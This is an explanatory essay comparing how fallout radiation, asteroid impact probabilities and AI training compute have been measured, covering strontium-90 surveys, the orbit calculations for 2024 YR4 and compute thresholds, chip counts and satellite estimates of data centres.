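On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. White ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and the crew fell ill. A month and a half later two physicists measured the boat's hull with a radiation meter and found more than a hundred times the natural level, according to *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*.

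A meter could show that the boat was dangerous, but doctors at the University of Tokyo's hospital needed to know which radioactive elements the men had absorbed. At their request, Kimura, Minami and colleagues separated the ash into groups of elements, using chemical reactions and a resin that releases different elements at different times. They started on 18 March and reported the amounts of strontium and related elements on 31 March. The ash was mostly calcium hydroxide, from coral that the explosion had burned. Their paper, *Radiochemical Analysis of "Bikini Ashes" fallen on Board the No.5 Fukuryu Maru* (1954), reports 17 radioactive isotopes in the ash, including strontium-90 and traces of plutonium.

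One of the 17 was uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. Its abundance showed that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium, a design feature the US government was keeping secret. The Japanese chemists had no access to the weapon and no help from its makers. Four other universities also analysed the ash, as the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum's *Let's Look at the Special Exhibit* recounts, and in May the Japanese government sent a research ship to Bikini. Its scientists found significant contamination in all the plankton and tuna they sampled within 150 km.

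### Project Sunshine

The US government had begun its own worldwide survey, Project Sunshine, in 1953. Washington State University's *Historian researching secret investigation of radioactive fallout* describes it as a secret international programme to find out how much fallout was in the environment and, above all, what effects strontium-90 might have. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built America's nuclear weapons, ran the project. Laboratories at the University of Chicago, Columbia University and the AEC's New York office analysed soil, alfalfa, dairy products, rainwater and human bones from some 20 foreign countries.

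The first readings were small and imprecise. Willard Libby's group in Chicago measured bone from 44 premature or stillborn babies in 1953 and found about 0.04 to 0.4 sunshine units. The uncertainty on the lowest reading was more than half its value. Secrecy also made the survey worse, because the scientists could not tell their suppliers what the samples were for and so had less choice of what to collect.

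At first, nobody outside the programme could check these figures. That began to change in 1956, when Libby and the Columbia group started publishing in scientific journals. The AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory later issued quarterly reports that included its own readings alongside milk readings by the US Public Health Service and food readings by a West German institute in Kiel.

### Two surveys of the same milk

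The Public Health Service started testing milk in five areas in 1957 and extended the tests to ten in 1958. Its staff collected milk from a single group of farms in each area on one day each month. Most of the AEC's samples were powdered milk, which was not necessarily what people drank.

Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of Consumer Reports, wanted a check from outside the government. It saw no good reason why the public should have to get its health advice from the agency that made the bombs, though it did not question the competence of that agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Its shoppers bought eight quarts of milk a week for four weeks in each of 48 American and two Canadian cities, usually from four major dairies. A laboratory then mixed equal portions of each city's 32 quarts into one sample.

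The average for the 48 American cities was 8.0 strontium units. The Public Health Service's average for its ten areas over roughly the same period was 7.6. The two surveys had seven cities in common, and there they agreed less closely:

| City, July–August 1958 | Consumer Reports (strontium units) | Public Health Service (strontium units) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Austin | 2.5 | 3.0 |
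| Chicago | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| New York | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Salt Lake City | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Spokane | 6.2 | 5.9 |

The gaps in Chicago and New York probably come more from the choice of farms than from the laboratories. Soil, rainfall and the depth of grass roots all affect how much strontium-90 a cow eats. In duplicate samples from two neighbouring farms in Virginia, one farm's milk measured 1.9 units both times and the other's measured 8.1 and 7.1. A laboratory could therefore get consistent results and still misjudge a city's supply if it sampled an unrepresentative dairy.

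Consumers Union was not fully independent of the AEC, which advised on the sampling plan and supplied some of the samples that showed the laboratory was reliable. Some link of this kind is hard to avoid, because when laboratories without a shared standard get different results, they cannot tell whether the milk differed or the measurements did. Consumers Union had also tested the laboratory with its own samples, so the AEC could not easily have influenced the result.

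A more serious weakness was that milk measurements left out the strontium-90 in other foods. Consumers Union later analysed complete diets from 26 cities and milk from eight, and reported the results in *Strontium-90 in the Total Diet*. The strontium-90 level of the whole diet ranged from 0.94 to 1.74 times that of the local milk, so milk was not a reliable guide to people's intake. The difference was larger in Japan, where most of the strontium-90 came from rice.

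### Baby teeth

Bone would show what the body had absorbed, but researchers could obtain it only from the dead or from surgery. They could use milk teeth instead, since children shed them. The crowns of these teeth form before birth and in the first year or so of life, and they keep the strontium-90 they take up during that time.

In St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, formed by scientists and other residents, asked families to send in their children's baby teeth. Louise Zibold Reiss, the physician who directed the Baby Tooth Survey, published its first results in Science in 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. The paper covered 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Its most useful finding was that teeth and bones that grew under the same conditions took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could use a tooth to estimate how much strontium-90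 was in a child's skeleton.

They had to sort the teeth by type first. Rosenthal, who worked on the St. Louis teeth, modelled a tooth's reading as a weighted average:

tooth reading = X × (level before birth) + Y × (level after birth)

X and Y are the shares of the crown that form in each period. They are 0.32 and 0.68 for a milk incisor, and 0.05 and 0.95 for a second milk molar. A change in the mix of incisors and molars could therefore be mistaken for a change in fallout.

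Few outsiders could have repeated the measurements. The Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University that opened only in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Its staff shielded their counter with two 250-pound steel plates from the hull of a First World War battleship. Steel made before the nuclear age is valuable as shielding because newer steel can contain traces of radioactivity that add to the count.

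Later results showed that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The 1950 level was close to zero, so the ratio sounds more alarming than it should. Teeth were also a slow indicator, since children shed their first incisors at about six. Even so, the physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's findings to the US Senate in 1963 in support of the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

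### The same levels, opposite conclusions

In 1957, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists found little disagreement about how much radiation people were receiving, but said that people could legitimately draw conflicting conclusions about the hazard from the same facts. In February 1959, for example, Conrad Straub, who led radiological health research at a federal centre in Cincinnati, said that strontium-90 had never reached harmful levels anywhere in the United States, as *Dangerous Level Never Reached* reported. The next month, Consumer Reports told its readers that fallout had certainly caused some individual tragedies, although nobody could identify the victims.

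Nobody doubted that large doses cause cancer. Doctors had seen it in women who painted watch dials with radium and in survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. The dispute was about doses hundreds or thousands of times smaller. If harm is proportional to dose all the way down, then

extra cases = risk per rad × average dose × number of people

and a minute risk spread over billions of people still means many deaths. If harm begins only above some threshold, and nobody's total dose reaches it, the number of extra cases is zero.

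Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, argued in Science in May 1957 that the harm from radiation was proportional to the dose. He compared leukaemia rates among bomb survivors, radiologists and patients who had received X-ray treatment, and found that the rates rose in a straight line with dose. He estimated that fallout would eventually cause about 40 additional cases of leukaemia a year in the United States. The chemist Linus Pauling used this estimate to warn the public about nuclear tests. Many leukaemia specialists believed instead that radiation caused the disease only above a threshold dose, perhaps around 50 rads.

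The AEC claimed that the tests would not harm human health (Caron, 2003, *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*). Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television in 1958 and replied that nobody had proved the damage with clear statistics, and that there might be no damage. But in May 1959 Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, gave Congress a figure of 500 "tragedies" a year, covering cancers, hereditary defects and stillbirths (press report, *Effect of Fallout*).

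Teller was right about the statistics, but they could not support a claim of safety either. American doctors expected about 8,000 cases of leukaemia a year. Chance moves such a total by roughly its square root, or about 90 cases here, so nobody would notice 40 more. Over 20 years, the expected total would be 160,000, the chance variation about 400 and the excess 800. A statistician might just detect that excess if nothing else had changed the leukaemia rate.

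Most of the uncertainty lay further along the path from source to harm, so better measurements of milk would not have helped much. *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by UN staff and scientific experts, lists 16 steps between strontium-90 in the stratosphere and leukaemia. They include how quickly the strontium falls, how much reaches food, how long bone retains it and how close it lies to the marrow. Many of these steps rest on assumptions that nobody could then verify.

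The paper calculated how many leukaemia cases one year of testing, at the average rate of 1954 to 1958, would eventually cause worldwide. If harm was proportional to dose, testing would cause 820 cases if everyone lived on a milk diet and 4,920 if everyone lived on rice, which supplies more strontium-90 per gram of calcium. On the same assumption, one year of natural radiation would cause 6,800. If radiation was harmless below some threshold dose, testing would cause cases only among people whose dose from all sources exceeded it, which might mean none. The two sides could identify the curve they disagreed about, which related radiation dose to leukaemia cases, but nobody can yet identify such a curve for AI test scores and harm.

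Official limits did not settle how much exposure was safe. Authorities had lowered the "permissible" dose for radiation workers from 100 rads a year in 1928 to 5 in 1957, and they commonly divided the workers' limit by ten to get one for the public. The international limit for strontium-90 in bone was 100 units. Consumer Reports derived a figure of about 150 by a similar method, but conceded that the right value might be anywhere from a fifth to ten times that.

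### The UN report and the low-dose question since

In August 1958 the UN's scientific committee on radiation published its first report. Its members came from 15 countries, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, they concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm to later generations, and perhaps also to harm the people exposed. They could not calculate the effects of low doses precisely, and warned that their estimates might be too low or too high. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) explains that they used both models for leukaemia and treated them as equally valid.

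The committee nevertheless agreed that ending the contamination from nuclear tests would benefit human health. It voted ten to three against a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt to the tests, with the United States and Britain in the majority. Cold War rivals could therefore endorse the same account of the readings and the uncertainties while disagreeing about whether to call for an immediate halt.

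American scientists soon challenged the even-handed treatment of the two models. In 1959 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences said that considerable experimental evidence pointed away from a straight line, and so presumably towards a threshold. But during the 1960s official bodies described the straight line as an upper limit on the risk, and in 1972 an academy committee used it to estimate cancer risks at low doses, although no experiment had confirmed it at those doses. The members of the academy's next general review, in 1980, split three ways over the shape of the curve. By 1990 their successors were using the straight line again, with risk estimates three to four times higher than before. The modern rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable also assumes that any dose may be harmful. Lewis had proposed the rule by 1960, according to the Institute of Medicine,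 and the AEC wrote it into federal regulations in 1972.

Scientists still disagree about whether the straight-line model, in which harm is proportional to dose, holds at low doses. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine doubted that it does, and a year later the US academy judged that it fitted the evidence best. A 2023 study by David Richardson and colleagues of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and that the effect was no weaker among workers who had received less than 10 rads. But 10 rads is more than a hundred times the lifetime bone-marrow dose that the UN working paper estimated for people on a milk diet if testing stopped in 1958. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the straight-line model.

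## How does an asteroid's orbit become an agreed probability of impact?

Astronomers agree on whether a given orbit ends in a collision because they can work it out from the laws of motion, whereas scientists who agreed on the dose from fallout still disagreed about the harm it would cause. Astronomers can therefore calculate an asteroid's impact probability by finding what share of the orbits that fit the observations end in a collision. In early 2025 they did this for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. For more than three weeks its calculated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 was over 1%, but astronomers have since ruled out an impact on that date.

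### From points of light to orbits

Each observation of an asteroid consists of a time and two angles that give its position in the sky. Astronomers find the angles by comparing the asteroid's position with those of nearby stars, which they know. They send the results to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which publishes positions from observatories around the world.

The NASA-funded ATLAS survey recorded asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the survey reported four positions about three hours later, accurate to roughly 0.2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Within half a day, observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia had added their own. The observer in Japan was an independent astronomer using a telescope with a mirror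 only 26 cm across.

Three centres turn these positions into impact probabilities. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs a system called Sentry, the European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis, and a service called NEODyS grew out of the University of Pisa. Six numbers define an orbit: the asteroid's position and velocity at one moment, in three dimensions. Each centre looks for the six that make this sum as small as possible:

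S = Σ [(observed position − predicted position) / uncertainty]²

Dividing by the uncertainty makes a precise observation count for more than a rough one. Many slightly different orbits fit the data almost as well as the best one. A centre could pick 10,000 of them, favouring those that fit best, and calculate where the asteroid would go on each one by 2032 under the gravity of the Sun, planets and Moon. If 310 of them lead to a collision with Earth, the impact probability is 3.1%. Estimating very small probabilities this way would require enormous numbers of trial orbits, so JPL uses a method that needs less computing.

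### Why the probability rises before it collapses

A tiny error in an asteroid's speed grows over eight years into an error of millions of kilometres, mostly along the asteroid's path. The possible positions of 2024 YR4 in December 2032 therefore formed a long, thin strip, with Earth as a small target on it. A simple formula gives the approximate chance of a hit:

P ≈ W / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

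Here d is the distance between Earth and the asteroid on the best-fitting orbit, σ is the standard deviation of the asteroid's position along the strip, and W is the width of the target. Earth is about 12,750 km wide, but its gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss, which widens the target to about 16,700 km in this case. With JPL's published distances and uncertainties, the formula comes close to JPL's own probabilities:

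| Date in 2025 | Distance from Earth on the best-fitting orbit (km) | Uncertainty, 3σ (km) | Formula | JPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 2,552,000 | 9,620,000 | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| 27 January | 6,800 | 1,605,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 123,000 | 458,000 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 20 February | 241,000 | 291,000 | 0.3% | 0.27% |
| 23 February | 268,000 | 207,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |

On 27 January the best-fitting orbit led almost straight to Earth, but the probability of impact was 1.2% because the asteroid could easily have been several hundred thousand kilometres away. By 18 February the best-fitting orbit missed Earth by a third of the distance to the Moon, but the probability was at its highest because the strip had shrunk by more than two-thirds and Earth, still on it, took up a larger share. Observations over the next five days shortened the strip until Earth lay beyond its end,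 and the probability fell sharply. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, gave the all-clear, with a remaining chance of 1 in 26,000 (IAWN (2025)).

A rising probability does not mean that the earlier values were wrong. At first, the probability changes in much the same way whether an asteroid will hit Earth or narrowly miss. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, simulated how future observations might change JPL's estimate of the impact probability, then about 1.6%. The probability was likely to drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would exceed 20% before the asteroid faded from view. If the calculations are sound, about 99 in every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will turn out to be harmless.

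### How closely the centres agreed

The three centres started from the same public data but did not always get the same answer. Borzych (2025), who reviewed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, found that their first estimates of the impact probability, about 0.05%, were within 20% of one another. In late January, however, JPL's estimate was 0.5%, while ESA's was 0.99% and NEODyS's was 0.89%.

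The differences came from judgements about the data, such as how much weight to give each observation and which ones to discard, rather than from the laws of motion. About a fifth of the observations arrived in an old format that couldn't record uncertainties, and a few observatories had used outdated star catalogues. Astronomers also searched old images for earlier sightings, since one good position from years before could have settled whether the asteroid would hit. They rejected a supposed sighting from 2018 because the asteroid would have been too faint for that telescope to detect.

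Staff from the centres met on 22 and 23 January to find out why their results differed. According to Farnocchia's slides, they accepted minor differences but agreed that their estimates should all cross 1% at the same time. The warning network notifies the United Nations at that level. All three centres' estimates crossed it on 27 January. Their agreement that day is weak evidence that independent groups get the same result, because the centres had partly arranged that agreement.

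The results at the peak are better evidence. The centres still used their own methods, and on 18 February they calculated 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Japan's space agency, using its own software, obtained similar but slightly lower values throughout. That would be poor agreement for Dobson instruments, but the differences had no practical effect here and disappeared as better observations came in.

None of these agencies is hostile to the others, but a government that distrusted them all could download the positions, add some from its own telescopes and repeat the calculation. One amateur used the public data to make a fairly accurate map of where 2024 YR4 might land. A newspaper then redrew the map and wrongly added several countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

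### The Torino and Palermo scales

An impact probability doesn't measure how much damage the asteroid would do, so astronomers also use two scales that combine probability with size or energy. The Torino scale, introduced in 1999, is meant for the public. It runs in whole numbers from 0, which means no real chance of a collision, to 10, which means a certain collision that would devastate the planet. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on 27 January 2025. Only Apophis, which is more than five times as wide, has ranked higher. It reached level 4 for a few days in December 2004, until astronomers found it in older images and ruled out the impact.

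Whole numbers are easy to understand, but they exaggerate small differences. In the first days after the discovery of 2024 YR4, ESA and NEODyS placed it at level 1 and JPL at level 0, although they had calculated almost the same probability of impact.

Specialists use the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas, Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed in 2002. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the chance that some other object will deliver at least as much energy before that date:

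PS = log₁₀(P / (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is the energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the background rate, the expected number of impacts a year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and each additional unit multiplies the threat by ten.

JPL assumed that 2024 YR4 was 55 metres wide and made of ordinary stone, which gives a mass of about 220,000 tonnes. At 17.2 km a second, its energy (half the mass times the speed squared) would be about 7.8 megatons. On 18 February 2025, P was 0.031 and T was about 7.9 years, so:

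f = 0.03 × 7.8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0058 a year

f × T ≈ 0.046

PS = log₁₀(0.031 / 0.046) ≈ −0.17

With JPL's energy of 7.7 megatons, a probability of 3.07% and 7.84 years until the possible impact, the formula gives −0.175. JPL published −0.18, and the difference is due to rounding. The asteroid's risk was therefore about two-thirds of the background risk. Apophis had reached +1.07 in 2004, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025).

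The background rate is much less certain than the orbit. The Palermo formula implies an impact of at least 7.7 megatons about every 170 years, whereas Farnocchia's slides give an average interval of about 5,000 years for asteroids of this size. With the longer interval, 2024 YR4 would have been about 20 times as threatening as the background, with a Palermo value near +1.3. The scale is useful for ranking asteroids because everyone applies the same formula, but a value just below zero is not good evidence that a threat is smaller than the background.

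### The Moon

Astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, but the last observations of 2025, from the James Webb Space Telescope, left a 4.3% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day in 2032. To do so, it would have had to pass through a window about 2,600 km wide. The best-fitting orbit passed about 10,000 km from the middle of that window, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. With these figures, the formula above gives a probability of 4.2%.

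Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look. But in February 2026 a team used Webb to find the asteroid when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*). Three groups within the team measured its position separately and agreed to within about 0.05 arcseconds. The data cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32 and put the asteroid about 20,000 km outside the window. It will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and cannot hit Earth in the next hundred years. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid's path had not shifted and that astronomers now knew it more precisely.

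### How a forecast can serve as a reading

The ozone and strontium-90 readings measured something already present, whereas an impact probability concerns an event years away that will probably never happen. It can still serve as a reading because everyone accepts the model that connects the observations to the event, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the observations. When two centres disagree, their staff can trace the difference to particular data. People who put a probability on an AI catastrophe share no such model.

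An agreed model can still be wrong, as the models of ozone loss were before 1985. The laws of motion have passed far more tests than those models had. De Wit and colleagues found 2024 YR4 only half a standard deviation from the position predicted by the 2025 orbit. They also checked for forces other than gravity. Allowing for the strongest, a slight push that an asteroid gets as it gives off heat absorbed from the sun, increased the uncertainty by only 5%.

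The record of past alarms is a weak test of impact probabilities. ESA counts about 60 other asteroids that reached level 1 on the Torino scale, all of which later dropped to zero. Even if each had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth, the expected number of impacts would have been 0.06, so the absence of any impact is little evidence that the probabilities were right. Asteroids too small to destroy a city provide a more direct test. In October 2008 astronomers found one about 4 metres wide and calculated that it would hit Earth within a day. It exploded over the Nubian Desert in Sudan some 20 hours after its discovery, and searchers later collected fragments.

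An impact probability, unlike an ozone reading, describes what astronomers know at the time and changes as they learn more. The 3.1% of 18 February 2025 was obsolete within a week, whereas the ozone reading over Halley in October 1984 still holds for that month. Borzych notes that reporters often asked why the number kept changing. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss.

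### Unseen asteroids and uncertain damage

The method works only for asteroids that somebody has seen. ATLAS found 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach, as it moved out of the daytime sky. Nobody had spotted the asteroid about 20 metres wide that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. For undiscovered objects, astronomers can estimate only how often an asteroid of a given size hits Earth on average, so an empty list of known threats does not mean Earth is safe.

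Astronomers must also keep tracking an asteroid after they discover it, which is hard with small ones because they fade quickly. The radar specialist Lance Benner says the giant radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have resolved 2024 YR4's impact probability within weeks. Borzych expects two new observatories, Vera Rubin in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor in space, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes. De Wit and colleagues warn that astronomers may then lack the telescope time to follow them all, which would leave more asteroids with unresolved probabilities.

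Estimates of damage are much less precise than estimates of the orbit. Astronomers knew only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres wide until Webb measured its heat in March 2025. Energy increases with the cube of the width, so this range corresponds to 3 to 34 megatons, and to Palermo values from −0.5 to +0.3 at the peak. Webb's measurement narrowed the estimate to 60 metres, plus or minus 7, which still allows the energy to vary by a factor of two. The news site TribLive reported the physicist Mark Boslough as saying that nobody knew how dense or porous the asteroid was, so its mass was uncertain too. Astronomers could calculate its arrival time to within minutes, but they could not tell whether it would flatten a city or mostly break up in the air.

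## Does AI have a physical quantity that outsiders can measure?

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips, the size of the buildings and their electricity use, and from these roughly how much computation a company could perform. These quantities describe the source of the danger, as tonnes of CFCs did for ozone loss, but they do not show what a model can do or how it will behave.

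### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives:

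training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2024 the technology company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and reported that it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with a detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher.

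Analysts can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It falls well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Utilisation usually lies between 20% and 60%, so even if an outsider knew the number of chips and the dates, their highest and lowest estimates of total operations could differ by a factor of three.

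Most companies publish less than Meta did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives its figures for well-documented models a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, where staff relied on second-hand reports, the factor is 31, so the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Epoch AI has information on the training hardware of only 38% of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private.

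Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when other evidence is scarce. It advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

A rival government cannot properly repeat any of these calculations without the developer's help. Training also leaves no trace in the air, unlike illicit CFC-11 production.

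### The legal thresholds

Legislators chose training compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and their estimates may be off by up to 30% (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

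| Model or law | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | 10 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | 50 |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 is the largest for which Epoch AI lists a compute figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If that trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's did, but companies have not published the figures that would confirm this.

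At this rate, a fixed threshold falls behind the frontier by a factor of ten about every 17 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2028. Regulators could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The same paper projects that about 14 to 16 models would qualify. That would keep regulators' workload steady, but training a larger model could remove an older one from regulation without making the older one any safer.

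Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also note that better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation, are a reason to lower it. These thresholds are administrative lines, like the permissible radiation doses of the 1950s, and nobody has shown that danger begins at any of them.

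### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies dominate several steps in making advanced chips. But chipmakers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates the number for Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing its revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price.

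In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many chips of its last two generations the company had shipped outside China, which allowed Epoch AI to check its method. For the older generation, Epoch AI's estimate was 4.3 million and Huang's figure was 4 million. For the newer one, its estimate was 2.54 million and his figure was 3 million, which made the estimate about 15% too low, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. These errors are small by the standards of AI measurement. The method is less secure for the Chinese company Huawei, whose chips a rival government would most want to count, because Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates.

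Epoch AI converts different kinds of chip into "H100-equivalents" so that it can add them up. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, it divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

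The unit makes totals easy to compare, but it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Sales figures also do not show who uses the chips, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI companies. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that a US rule has, since 19 November 2026, required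 licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Customs records alone cannot show whether a data centre's operator is obeying such a rule, because the chips stay where they are while the customers change. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like the identity checks banks run on their customers.

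### Data centres from space

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A large data centre therefore needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of which usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how staff turn these photographs into an estimate of computing capacity:

1. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
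2. They estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, and from that how much power the computers use.
3. They divide this power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the supporting equipment, to get the number of chips.
4. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each.

Epoch AI staff counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Staff once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of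 that size. The method does not work on standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

The method works in China. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judged that buildings at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia were operating from the blur of spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI had to infer which Huawei chips were inside and also relied on local reports of how full the buildings were. By its figures for power use, 170 megawatts would run about 117,000 H100s, so misidentifying the chips can distort the capacity estimate as much as miscounting the fans.

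If the whole Horinger site trained one model at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would take less than two days. A satellite image can therefore show that a site could do a training run above the legal threshold, but not whether it did, since the same chips could have been used to answer customers' questions.

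Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the satellite images. So a second team might interpret the same image differently.

### From computation to capability and harm

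More training compute tends to produce better models. In an Epoch AI study of 231 language models, cited by Erben and colleagues, models with larger training runs were better at predicting the next token in a text. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks, though less closely, and it predicts performance on any one task poorly. This is a serious limitation, because catastrophic misuse might depend on a single ability, such as designing a pathogen.

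The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so 10^25 FLOP of training produces a more capable model each year. Many models now also reason at length before they answer, and longer reasoning improves the results without adding to their training compute.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities with much less computation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the computation used to generate such artificial training data in a model's total. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, partly because an inspector can't easily tell whether a dataset contains a model's output, or which model produced it.

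Other disputes about counting are just as hard to settle. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total could be 10^26 FLOP (the sum) or 10^25 (the largest single model). Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide computation.

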